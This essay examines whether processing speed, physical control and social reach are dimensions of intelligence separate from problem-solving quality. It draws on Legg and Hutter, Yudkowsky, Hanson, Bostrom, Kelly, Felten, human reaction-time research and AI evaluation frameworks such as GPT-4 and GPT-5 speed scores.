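# Speed, Physical Control and Social Reach as Dimensions of Intelligence

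## What does it mean to give intelligence more than one dimension?

People who study machines have mostly used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems. Researchers who compare AI systems tend to rank them on one scale, by the difficulty of the problems they can solve. Several writers think this leaves out quantities that strongly affect what a system can do, and three come up repeatedly. Processing speed is how much cognitive work a system does per unit of clock time. Physical control is the set of changes it can make to hardware, machines and the material world. Social reach is the number of people it can influence, together with the size and duration of the effect on each. A dimension here is any quantity by which systems can be ordered and which can change while the others stay fixed.

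The ideas behind speed, physical control and social reach come from different people, who proposed them separately and for different purposes. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has written about speed as separate from intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes more from authority and trust than from clever scheming. Others have asked what a machine gains from controlling hardware.

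Suppose two systems attempt the same thousand problems with no time limit and solve exactly the same ones. One takes a week to answer each problem, runs on a single computer with no network connection, and shows its work to one engineer. The other answers in a second, operates a chemistry laboratory and a fleet of delivery robots, and talks with fifty million people a day. Is the second system more intelligent than the first?

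Intuition is not much help in deciding what counts as intelligence. Most people would not call a neighbour cleverer for owning a crane or presenting a television programme, but they might well do so if she saw in a second what takes everyone else a week. Speed therefore seems closer to intelligence than physical control or social reach, and a definition should ideally settle whether it is part of intelligence.

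### Two definitions, and what they do with time, tools and influence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized what ten definitions by psychologists and others have in common: intelligence is how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. Their definition is still a standard reference point, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses it as one of several candidates for a definition that would fit any kind of system.

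Their formal version works like a game with turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward; the agent replies with an action; the environment sends the next observation and reward, and so on. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and gets paid when it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, subject to a limit on total reward:

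Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent π can expect in environment μ. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts for 1,024 times less. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it plays chess superbly but does nothing useful in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher. Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition and leave a practical test for later.

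This set-up has no clock, so how long the agent thinks between turns does not affect its score. Two agents that always choose the same actions are the same function π and score the same, even if one takes a microsecond over each action and the other takes a year. The measure does reflect how quickly an agent learns, but it counts this in turns, so faster chips would not change the score. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the explorer is far behind, with 36 points to about 90, but after 1,000 turns it leads by roughly 936 to 900.

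Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. Other definitions include them. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider such additions superfluous if limits on computing are a basic fact about the world, because every real agent then works under them anyway. If the limits are not basic, they consider the additions wrong, because someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would rank it above the human just because its brain is smaller.

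The rat is a good argument about brain size but a weaker one about speed, since a rat that matched a human in a thousandth of the time probably would impress people. The "superfluous" half of the dilemma depends on whether the chips count as part of the agent. Suppose a ball is falling and the environment does not wait, so an agent that has not yet decided has in effect sent a blank symbol. If the chips count, a slow system drops the ball, which lowers its V and therefore its Υ, so speed is already included in the total. If they don't, speed stays outside the definition. Either way, the definition does not treat speed as a separate quantity.

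Tools and influence get similar treatment. The agent chooses from a list of symbols to send, and the environment determines their effects. A command that opens a valve and a command that prints a word are both actions. Other people are part of the environment too, as Legg and Hutter say of culture. On this view, the laboratory and the fifty million listeners are part of the connected system's situation, and the isolated system would do equally well in its place. An agent still needs some channel to the outside, if only so that anyone can detect its intelligence. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias argued over whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess without a human to move its pieces. One claimed to live near a tree that was an excellent chess player, if only it could communicate. Another asked how anyone would distinguish Deep Blue from a heavy inert metal box if it had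 no actuators at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, took a different approach that includes resources. *Optimization* (2008) begins with the size of the target that a process can hit. This is the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high, in the process's own order of preference, as the outcome it achieved. If only one outcome in a million is that good, the process has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation power, since 2 to the power of 20 is a little over a million. A working car is a very small target because almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would drive.

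That gives optimisation power. To get intelligence, Yudkowsky suggests dividing it by the resources used. Without a step like this, as a commenter under the post observed, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility in turn. Natural selection would also rate as highly intelligent. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took billions of years and whole ecosystems, and Yudkowsky wants to be able to call it stupid by human standards.

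How the two imagined systems compare depends on what goes into the denominator. If it is time, the fast system is hundreds of thousands of times more intelligent, since a week has about 600,000 seconds. But the two may be equally intelligent if the denominator is arithmetic operations, because the fast one may be running exactly the same steps on better chips. Yudkowsky does not choose between these measures.

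Tools raise a further difficulty. Another commenter said that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might assemble a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could manage only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. The number of bits differs between the two places even though his brain is the same. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes rather than optimisers, because a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and no one person's head contains the process. That seems right, but it means that the number measures a person together with his equipment. When Yudkowsky wants to discuss the mind alone, he explicitly sets the equipment aside. For example, his *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) denies high intelligence to anything that could not build a wooden wagon even if it wanted to "and had hands".

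Influence raises the same problem. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked what separates optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Dividing by resources partly answers this, because a billionaire who hires a thousand engineers has a billion in the denominator. But it works only for resources that have a price or a unit, and it is hard to measure how much an office-holder uses when people obey because they consider the office legitimate.

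The economist Robin Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". Yudkowsky gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than the 40-bit one, and the two minds may be far from equally well designed. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can be ranked and others cannot. Another objection is that people ordinarily use "intelligent" to mean power, not efficiency. If a supercomputer thinks at the level of a nine-year-old and a telephone thinks at the level of an eight-year-old with a thousandth of the resources, people will still call the supercomputer smarter.

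Hanson's alternative was the production function, which in economics gives a system's output on a task as a function of its various inputs and features. He did not draw up a list of inputs for AI, but the quantities at issue slot in easily:

output = f(problem-solving quality, speed, physical control, social reach)

Here quality means how hard a problem the system can solve with fixed time, tools and access. The gain in output from increasing one input alone usually depends on the levels of the others. For example, doubling the speed of a system that spends most of its time waiting for a courier adds very little output. This formulation doesn't determine which inputs should be called "intelligence", a question Hanson considered one of the hard parts, but researchers can study the inputs without settling it first.

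### The general factor

IQ tests usually keep resources constant, with a fixed time and no mechanical aids, so that differences in scores mostly reflect differences between people. Speed has had an uncertain place in intelligence testing from the beginning. Francis Galton's early tests measured reaction times and physical coordination. Alfred Binet's 1905 tests turned to more complex mental tasks and predicted school performance well. Speed returned in 1938, when Louis Thurstone included "perceptual speed" among seven primary mental abilities.

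The strongest evidence for a single scale of human intelligence is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman called what lies behind these correlations g, for general intelligence. It is the best-known example of a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among many tests. Researchers find such quantities through factor analysis, which in its simplest form treats each person's score on a test as a multiple of a hidden quantity, g, plus a remainder specific to that test. The multiplier is the test's loading. If the remainders are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The analyst starts with a table of observed correlations and finds the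 loadings that would produce it. If one hidden quantity reproduces the table well, there is a case for one score. If some clusters of tests correlate more than the loadings predict, the analyst adds further factors.

A general factor, g, does not rule out further dimensions. Legg and Hutter point out that one can picture a hierarchy with g at the top and specialised abilities below it, and that a person may have both a high g and an unusually good musical sense. Many psychologists accept some version of this hierarchy.

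A larger reason for caution in applying g to machines is that factor analysis works on differences within a population and cannot detect a quantity on which the members barely differ. No human in any sample thinks a thousand times faster than the others, controls ten thousand arms, or holds private conversations with fifty million people at once. Even if a single general factor explained all the differences in human ability, we would not know whether speed, control and reach vary independently of problem-solving in AI systems.

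### Three senses of "separable"

The claim that speed, physical control or social reach is separate from intelligence can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

People who call two traits separate dimensions may mean only that the two differ in meaning. To show this, they need only describe a coherent case in which one trait varies without the other, as with the slow and fast systems above. Such a case doesn't show that the traits are uncorrelated in practice. Height and weight also differ in meaning, but taller people tend to weigh more.

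Calling two properties separate dimensions may mean that they are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other across some population of systems. Height and weight are not independent, because they correlate. Showing independence requires data on many systems, and the result holds only for the population studied. It might change next year when laboratories release different systems.

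Or they may mean that someone can change one without changing the other. Height and weight meet this condition, at least in one direction, since an adult can gain ten kilos without growing taller. The definition of a dimension given at the start uses this sense. It matters most to an engineer or a regulator, who wants to know what happens if someone adds chips or removes a network connection.

Two dimensions of intelligence can be independent without being separately controllable, or the reverse. AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* gives the example of learning and doing. People call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do. In normal humans the two always go together, though an adult with a certain kind of amnesia can keep great expertise and learn nothing new. In AI development they are typically separate stages, since engineers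 train a system, test it, and then deploy it. A survey of healthy humans would therefore be a poor guide to which abilities can be separated in a machine.

The opposite can also happen. A developer who lets a system reason for longer usually gets better answers, but gets them later. If the developers with the best systems also buy the fastest chips, quality and speed might show no correlation across the products on sale, even though every developer faces this trade-off. A correlation near zero would therefore be poor evidence that a developer can increase speed without losing quality.

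The third sense seems somewhat plausible for AI systems at first glance, because an operator can run the same trained model on faster hardware, connect it to a laboratory, or offer it to a thousand times as many people. It is harder to tell what else these changes affect. Access to a search engine or a calculator, for example, usually improves a system's answers as well as expanding what it can act on, so a fair measure of problem-solving quality has to hold tools fixed.

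### Bostrom's three forms, and a different kind of reach

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes an earlier three-way division that is easy to confuse with this one. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, describes the three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things other animals cannot.

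Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence overlap only in part with speed, physical control and social reach. His speed form is about processing speed, and his quality form is close to problem-solving quality. His collective form is mostly about throughput, the total work a system finishes per unit of time when it does many things in parallel. None of the three corresponds to physical control or social reach.

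The forms show that "more intelligence" can mean different improvements with different effects. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. The guide suggests that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can do at least as well, though it allows that groups bring a diversity of knowledge and approaches. Large organisations also show how quality and speed can differ. A shop chain may spend months thinking very carefully about how to prevent theft, but when somebody pockets a packet of chewing gum, one employee responds at the speed of one employee, and the organisation contributes only what it worked out beforehand.

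Bostrom also distinguishes between a form's direct and indirect reach. Its direct reach is the range of tasks it can do now, and its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building the other forms. The three forms differ in direct reach, since each suits different tasks. Bostrom holds that their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually create the others. For example, a very fast mind could use its extra thinking time to design a mind of higher quality.

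This "reach" is a range of tasks, whereas social reach concerns people and effects on them. A collective of a million artificial mathematicians, sealed in a data centre and whose output nobody reads, would have enormous direct reach but no social reach. An unintelligent automated account with fifty million followers who do as it suggests would have enormous social reach but little direct reach.

Indirect reach does affect how much separate dimensions matter, though. If every advantage can be converted into every other, the dimensions may be real but not matter for long, because a system far ahead on one will soon be ahead on the rest. The conversion is the weak point, since a fast mind that designs a better one still needs somebody to make the chips, supply the electricity and run the training. If it has no machines to direct and nobody willing to follow its instructions, it has only the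 design. Physical control and social reach, which Bostrom's forms leave out, therefore seem to be conditions for moving from one form to another.

### Can one system still be smarter than another?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He compares ranking minds on a single scale to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below reptiles and reptiles below humans. Biologists have dropped that ladder, since every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. Kelly challenges believers in a ladder of intelligence to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, from least to most intelligent, and notes that science has no such ranking. He sees minds as bundles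 of different abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it is dim in other respects.

Computer scientists hold that all sufficiently general computers can carry out the same computations, but Kelly points out that this assumes unlimited memory and time. In the real world, he argues, two machines made of very different materials will not be equivalent, because one may produce in a second what the other produces too late to be useful. He concludes that the material a mind runs on shapes the kind of thinking it can do well. If he is right, speed is harder to separate from quality than a list of dimensions suggests, because a large enough difference in speed changes what a system can think about at all.

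Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answers Kelly's main claim in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions and uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several distinct skills, such as running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because each of them beats him at every one of these skills. If one thing exceeds another on every dimension, we can say which is ahead without a common scale.

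Felten's reply is surely correct as logic. Mathematicians say that one system dominates another when it is better on every dimension, and this relation yields the partial ordering that Yudkowsky was prepared to settle for. How often it decides a comparison depends on how strongly the dimensions are correlated. If two systems differ on n dimensions, and each dimension is an independent coin toss between them, then one of them dominates with probability 2 divided by 2 to the power n. That is one chance in eight with four dimensions and about one in half a million with twenty. Dominance is much more common when something like a general factor is at work, as it is between Felten and a professional ballplayer, because training and talent raise all the component skills together. His analogy doesn't establish that the dimensions of intelligence are correlated in this way, and the strength of his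 reply depends on whether they are. Felten himself expects a long period in which machines lead on some aspects and humans on others.

Kelly would add that trade-offs prevent one system from beating another on every dimension, since no engineer can optimise them all at once. That is true for fixed resources, but a system with a hundred times the resources can accept every trade-off and still be better on all of them. A reader who commented on Felten's post made the better objection that people know the component skills of centre field and can measure them, while it is not obvious that anyone knows this about intelligence.

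In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on that kind of doubt. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as a capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but draw the opposite conclusion about whether it can be reduced to a single score. They argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. If somebody did so anyway and gave a system an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X, there would always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gave a very different result.

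Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how the dimensions are weighted. For example, one system might score 8 for quality and 2 for speed, while another scores 5 and 6. If quality gets 70 per cent of the weight and speed gets the rest, the first system leads by 6.2 to 5.3. If quality gets 40 per cent, the second leads by 5.6 to 4.4. The problem is worse with quality, speed, control and reach, because their natural units differ, such as operations per second and numbers of people, and someone has to choose how to convert between them before weighting them.

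A formula fixes the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure, but the complexity of an environment still depends on which simple computer the programs are written for. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, and said that nobody had yet found an elegant solution.

The arbitrariness argument doesn't apply when one system leads on every dimension, because that system ranks first under any positive weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also acknowledge that a single number discards a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations among dimensions are weak. If AI systems turned out to have a strong general factor, most sensible weightings would agree on most rankings, and the choice among them, though arbitrary, would matter little. Their argument is also about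 general intelligence, whereas a hospital choosing software to read scans overnight has non-arbitrary reasons to weight accuracy and speed in a particular way.

Their view of physical circumstances weighs against counting control as part of intelligence. They think it would be unfair to put a server with a language model in the desert without a power source and conclude from its failure that it lacks general intelligence. Humans, too, would do badly in the deep sea. On this view, electricity and equipment are part of the setting in which a system uses its abilities, which is close to what Legg and Hutter's formula implies. Physical control could still be a dimension of what a system can do.

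*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in AGI Friday, a newsletter about advanced AI, calls the objection a quibble. It quotes a parody paper which argues that machines can never be larger than humans, because largeness might mean height, volume or weight, and humans differ on all of them. The parody makes the same point as Felten's reply, since a cargo ship is larger than a person on every plausible measure. The post's author then admits a limit to that reply, which is that an adult human is not smarter than a chimpanzee in literally every way. He says his argument does not depend on this, since humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. Those claims are fair, but they describe power, the ability to change the world as one wishes, whatever its source, rather than intelligence, which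 was the subject of the original question.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares. The supplement's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* argues that it is not, but that a clear gap still separates humans from chimpanzees. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* adds that even if AI is strongly superior on only one or two dimensions, "this may suffice for a decisive advantage". Speed is the clearest candidate. According to the supplement, transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so even at a thousand transistor steps for each neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

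Kelly took the lack of a single scale as a reason to worry less about superhuman machines, but it can also be a reason to worry more. If a lead on one dimension can be enough for dominance, a machine that trails humans on most measures might still be dangerous, and an average would hide it. The supplement presents this only as a possibility, however. It cites the Spanish conquistadors as people who turned relatively small advantages in science, technology and strategic planning into dominance. But they also had steel, horses, local allies and smallpox on their side, so their example cannot show how far a lead in thinking would have taken them without those.

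## Is speed part of intelligence or a separate quantity?

A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person benefits only if the extra thinking leads to better decisions or more finished work. Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence does not account for how fast an agent thinks, so it gives little help in deciding when that happens. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asked whether an explosion in computing power would also be an explosion in intelligence. To answer this, he varied the speed of an agent and the speed of its surroundings separately.

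### Faster agents and faster worlds

Suppose an agent receives one observation per second and can carry out 100 steps of reasoning in that time. Doubling its speed gives it 200 steps per observation. Hutter expects its decisions to improve because it can reflect more on what it has seen, though the world will seem slower to it and new information scarcer. He suspects, less confidently, that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. A detective with three clues will probably reason better in an hour than in a minute, but after a year of thinking she mostly needs more evidence.

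If someone doubles the speed of the surroundings instead, two observations arrive during every 100 steps. This has the same effect as slowing the agent down. Its decisions become better informed but less carefully reasoned, and they improve overall only if it has enough computing power to process the extra information. Hutter gives the example of a worker who would get more done by speeding up colleagues who respond very slowly. But faster surroundings would not help someone trying to catch a falling ball.

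If the agent and its environment both double in speed, the agent still has 100 steps for each observation and makes the same decisions as before. It cannot detect the change, because every clock available to it has sped up too. Hutter imagines a simulated world of uploaded human minds whose computers get faster and faster. The inhabitants would notice only if they could see the real world, where people would seem to slow down but not to get any stupider. An outsider might see the inhabitants do a century of work in a year. So a uniform speed-up matters only relative to something outside that has not sped up, which in practice means a deadline, a rival or a falling ball.

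Hutter then asks whether, if two programs give the same output for every input, the faster one is more intelligent. He doesn't settle the question, but his examples from games help. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has perfect strategies, and a player who has one can play faster but not more intelligently. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer in our universe could feasibly work it out, so extra speed can still improve a chess program's moves. Hutter also points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

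What makes the boundary hard to draw, in his view, is that many AI programs use "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. For such a program, quality depends on the number of steps it completes, which is its speed multiplied by the time available:

quality of answer = q(speed × time)

A slow system can catch up with a faster one by running for longer, but if there is a deadline, the faster system completes more steps and may give a better answer. The function q also flattens out in many cases. Hutter notes that some algorithms reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined problems if they have unlimited computing power, but tend to level off below it in realistic learning problems.

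Problem-solving quality can be defined as the difficulty of the problems a system can solve in a fixed time, but "fixed time" is ambiguous. Faster chips raise quality if the limit is an hour on the clock, which makes speed part of quality, but not if the limit is a fixed number of computing steps. To measure quality separately from speed, a tester needs to fix the number of steps, although most users care about clock time.

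### Reaction times and test scores

Psychologists can't run a person's mind on faster hardware, so they have had to study how speed correlates with test scores. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* explains that they mostly use tasks so simple that anyone could solve them given enough time. Differences between people then show up in how long they take.

*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. According to *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017), the correlations between intelligence and reaction time in that review ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.4 for a task with eight choices. The correlations are negative because people with higher intelligence scores tended to respond in less time.

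Der and Deary used data on 2,196 people from the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 or 69, to compare reaction times with reasoning scores. In the simple reaction test, each person rested a finger on a button and pressed it whenever a zero appeared on a small screen. In the four-choice test, one of four digits appeared and the person pressed the matching button. Everyone also took a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Higher reasoning scores went with shorter average reaction times, with correlations of −0.27, −0.30 and −0.32 in the three age groups for the simple test, and −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53 for the four-choice test.

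When Der and Deary pooled the three groups, the four-choice correlation strengthened to −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Older people were slower and also scored lower, so part of the pooled correlation reflected age differences. This is a good reason to distrust large correlations from mixed-age samples.

An inspection-time test measures speed without requiring a fast response. Two vertical lines flash on a screen, and the participant says which was longer. The difference is obvious, but the lines appear only briefly. The score is the shortest display time at which the person is still right, for example, 85 per cent of the time. A 1976 study found a correlation with IQ of about −0.9, high enough for inspection time to nearly replace the IQ test. Small samples with an artificially wide range of ability probably inflated the early figures, according to *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*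 (Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025). Later meta-analyses put the correlation at about −0.3, or −0.5 after statistical corrections.

If the correlation is −0.3, speed accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in scores, and someone one standard deviation faster than average would score about 4.5 IQ points above average. At −0.5, the figures are 25 per cent and 7.5 points. The relationship is real, but plenty of slow people can still have high scores.

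Part of the correlation between speed and intelligence may come from the intelligence tests themselves, since most have time limits and quick people answer more questions. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) examined this in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* with 200 people aged 17 to 30. Participants took a timed test of reasoning with figures, then pressed a key when a plus sign appeared in a box on a screen showing one, two or four boxes. Reaction times and reasoning scores correlated at −0.42, so faster people tended to score higher. Adjusting statistically for the time limit weakened the correlation to −0.32, a smaller drop than Borter and colleagues had expected.

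They then divided reaction time into a basic part, which stays the same however many boxes there are, and a part that grows with the number of boxes. Basic speed was almost uncorrelated with reasoning once they adjusted for the time limit (−0.07). The part that grows with the number of boxes correlated with reasoning at −0.48. Basic speed was instead related to how well people coped with the time limit.

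This result seems important for machines, because basic speed is the closest human equivalent of running the same program on a faster chip. People who reasoned well tended to lose little time when a decision became more complicated, which may depend more on how a mind handles choices than on how fast it runs. However, this is one study, its participants were mostly university students and had an average IQ of 110, and its hardest task had only four boxes.

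### Why a modest correlation settles little

The oldest explanation of the link between speed and intelligence compares people to computers. *Binet's Error*, an article on theories of intelligence, describes everyone as running essentially the same program on these easy tasks, with some people's processors finishing sooner. A faster processor would help with every kind of mental work, which could explain the general factor. The rival explanation is that people differ in cognitive control, which affects all the tests.

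Tsukahara and colleagues favour a version of the rival explanation. They measured attention control, the ability to focus intensely and keep focusing, with visual and auditory tasks, and found that it statistically explained the correlation between inspection time and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. They suggest that some people are both smarter and faster because they control their attention better. Inspection time, unlike other measures of processing speed, also predicted how much participants' accuracy declined as they sustained their attention.

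Some older experiments suggest the same thing. In one, 25 people judged the lines while doing a separate listening task. When told to concentrate on the listening, the more intelligent participants did worse on the lines, presumably because they were better at ignoring them. Faster processing alone would not easily explain that result, although the sample was very small. According to a summary of *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, which pooled 19 studies and nearly 3,800 people, a person's slowest responses predict IQ better than their fastest ones. Lapses of attention would produce that pattern too, since someone whose mind wanders will have a few very slow responses among many normal ones.

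A modest correlation fits both the view that speed is part of intelligence and the view that it is separate. Suppose speed is one component of general intelligence. If a speed test has a loading of 0.4 on the general factor and a reasoning test has a loading of 0.8, the two tests should correlate at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 (ignoring the sign). Now suppose speed is a separate trait, and attention affects both speed and reasoning. If attention correlates at 0.4 with speed and 0.8 with reasoning, and nothing else links them, the correlation is again 0.32. We can't use this number to choose between the views, because the two calculations differ only in what the hidden quantity is called. The data do rule out the extremes, since the corrected correlation would be close to −1 if speed were the same thing as intelligence and close to zero if the two were unrelated in humans.

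There are also two reasons not to apply the human figure to machines. First, people's speeds vary little. With one box on the screen, the slowest person in the study by Borter and colleagues took only about twice as long as the fastest. Second, speed may improve human thinking because of a weakness that computers lack. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* mentions the argument that processing and rehearsal in working memory compete for limited time, so a slow thinker may lose part of a problem before finishing with it. A language model's text doesn't fade while the model works on it. Running the same model on slower chips delays the answer but normally doesn't change its quality.

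### Two frameworks for testing AI

The same disagreement appears in work on testing AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy that psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Speed is one of the ten, and each contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score.

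Ten tests make up the speed component:

- searching a text or picture for a target
- comparing items to find a difference
- reading
- writing
- simple arithmetic
- reacting to a single stimulus
- reacting to one of several stimuli
- inspection time
- judging which of two things is, for example, larger
- moving a pointer

In a typical item, the system must give an immediate "hello" or draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. It earns 1 per cent on each test if it does at least as well as the average well-educated adult. Time it spends "thinking" about a simple task counts against it.

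GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored 3 per cent for speed, which they earned on reading, writing and arithmetic. Over the same period the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 per cent and the score for mathematics from 4 to 10. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear that problem-solving can improve while speed stays the same, because what the systems could do on the speed tests did change. GPT-4 scored zero on several of them because it could not process images or sound, and so could not do the task. GPT-5 could often do these tasks, but slowly. GPT-5 is also no longer a recent model, and newer ones may do better.

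A larger problem is that the test uses a pass mark, so a program that reads a novel in ten seconds gets the same 1 per cent for reading as one that barely keeps up with a person. This is reasonable for Hendrycks and colleagues' question, whether a machine can do what an adult does, since an assistant that needed a minute to say hello would clearly fall short of an adult. But as a measure of speed, it ignores almost all the variation between machines and people, and among machines.

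This also explains why the 3 out of 10 is compatible with the claim by Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, that artificial agents exceed humans in essentially all processing characteristics, including speed. A system can read a library faster than any person and still be slow to press a button when a light comes on.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, leave speed out of their framework. They accept that some human concepts, such as reasoning and comprehension, remain meaningful for machines, but describe processing speed as "not very insightful for AI systems". They support this with a citation rather than an argument, so the claim needs to be checked against the framework's purpose.

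"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales, estimates a system's abilities on the same scales, and uses both to predict whether the system will answer correctly. It applies this method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. Speed adds little to such predictions if nobody is timing the answers. Another reason to leave speed out, which the paper doesn't give, is that a model's speed, unlike a person's reaction time, depends on which chips it runs on and how many other users share them. The same model can run at different speeds in two data centres, so a single speed figure may reflect the data centre more than the model.

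Still, the results suggest that time matters. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at modelling other minds. A tester who records only that such a model was right leaves out how long it took, which would matter to a doctor who needs advice within ten seconds.

Of the two views, "not very insightful" seems the better judgment of speed as a component of a machine's intelligence, though speed does seem to matter for the machine's usefulness. Human evidence supports Hendrycks and colleagues in treating speed as a broad ability, but that evidence comes from people, who cannot switch to different hardware. For machines, it makes more sense to report speed separately, in units of time, and to say which hardware produced it.

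### Latency, throughput and copies

A machine's speed can be measured in at least two ways. Throughput is the amount of work it completes in a given time, including work done in parallel, and latency is the delay between a request and the response. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest speed tests that include both. They would test reading by the delay before a system begins to answer a prompt of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which language models read and write), and writing by the rate at which it produces tokens.

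A system that waits two seconds before answering and then writes 50 tokens a second takes 22 seconds to give a 1,000-token answer. A thousand copies can together produce 50,000 tokens a second and answer a thousand people at once, but each person still waits 22 seconds. Operators can also trade total output against waiting time. A chip that processes many users' requests together usually finishes more work in total, but each user waits longer.

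Copies help most when the work divides easily. A thousand copies can mark a thousand essays in the time one copy takes to mark one, but they are less useful for a proof in which every step depends on the last. Hutter points out that if extra computing power goes into adding inhabitants to the simulated world, no individual thinks faster, and each one's intelligence stays limited. The society may invent things faster, and an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result. The difference between speeding up individuals and adding more of them is roughly Bostrom's distinction between speed and collective superintelligence.

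Running several copies of a model can sometimes raise quality if somebody can recognise a right answer. If one attempt at a problem succeeds 10 per cent of the time, 20 independent attempts will include at least one success about 88 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Reliable tests make it easy to pick out a successful computer program, but picking out a successful business plan may take years. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are rarely as independent as the calculation assumes.

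A single copy of a model can trade speed for quality by reasoning for longer. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and at 100 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning add 200 seconds. If the operator doubles the speed of the chips, the user can get the same answer in 100 seconds or wait 200 seconds for one based on 40,000 tokens of reasoning. The better choice depends on the problem. More reasoning may find an error in a proof, but it won't improve on an immediate "hello". GPT-5's long thinking time was one reason it did badly on speed tests that a child could pass.

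Speed and quality are separate in the sense that an operator can change speed while holding the number of steps fixed. They are also exchangeable, because a developer can use extra speed to run more steps. This doesn't make them the same quantity, just as being able to give up income for leisure doesn't make income and leisure the same.

### When thinking isn't the slow part

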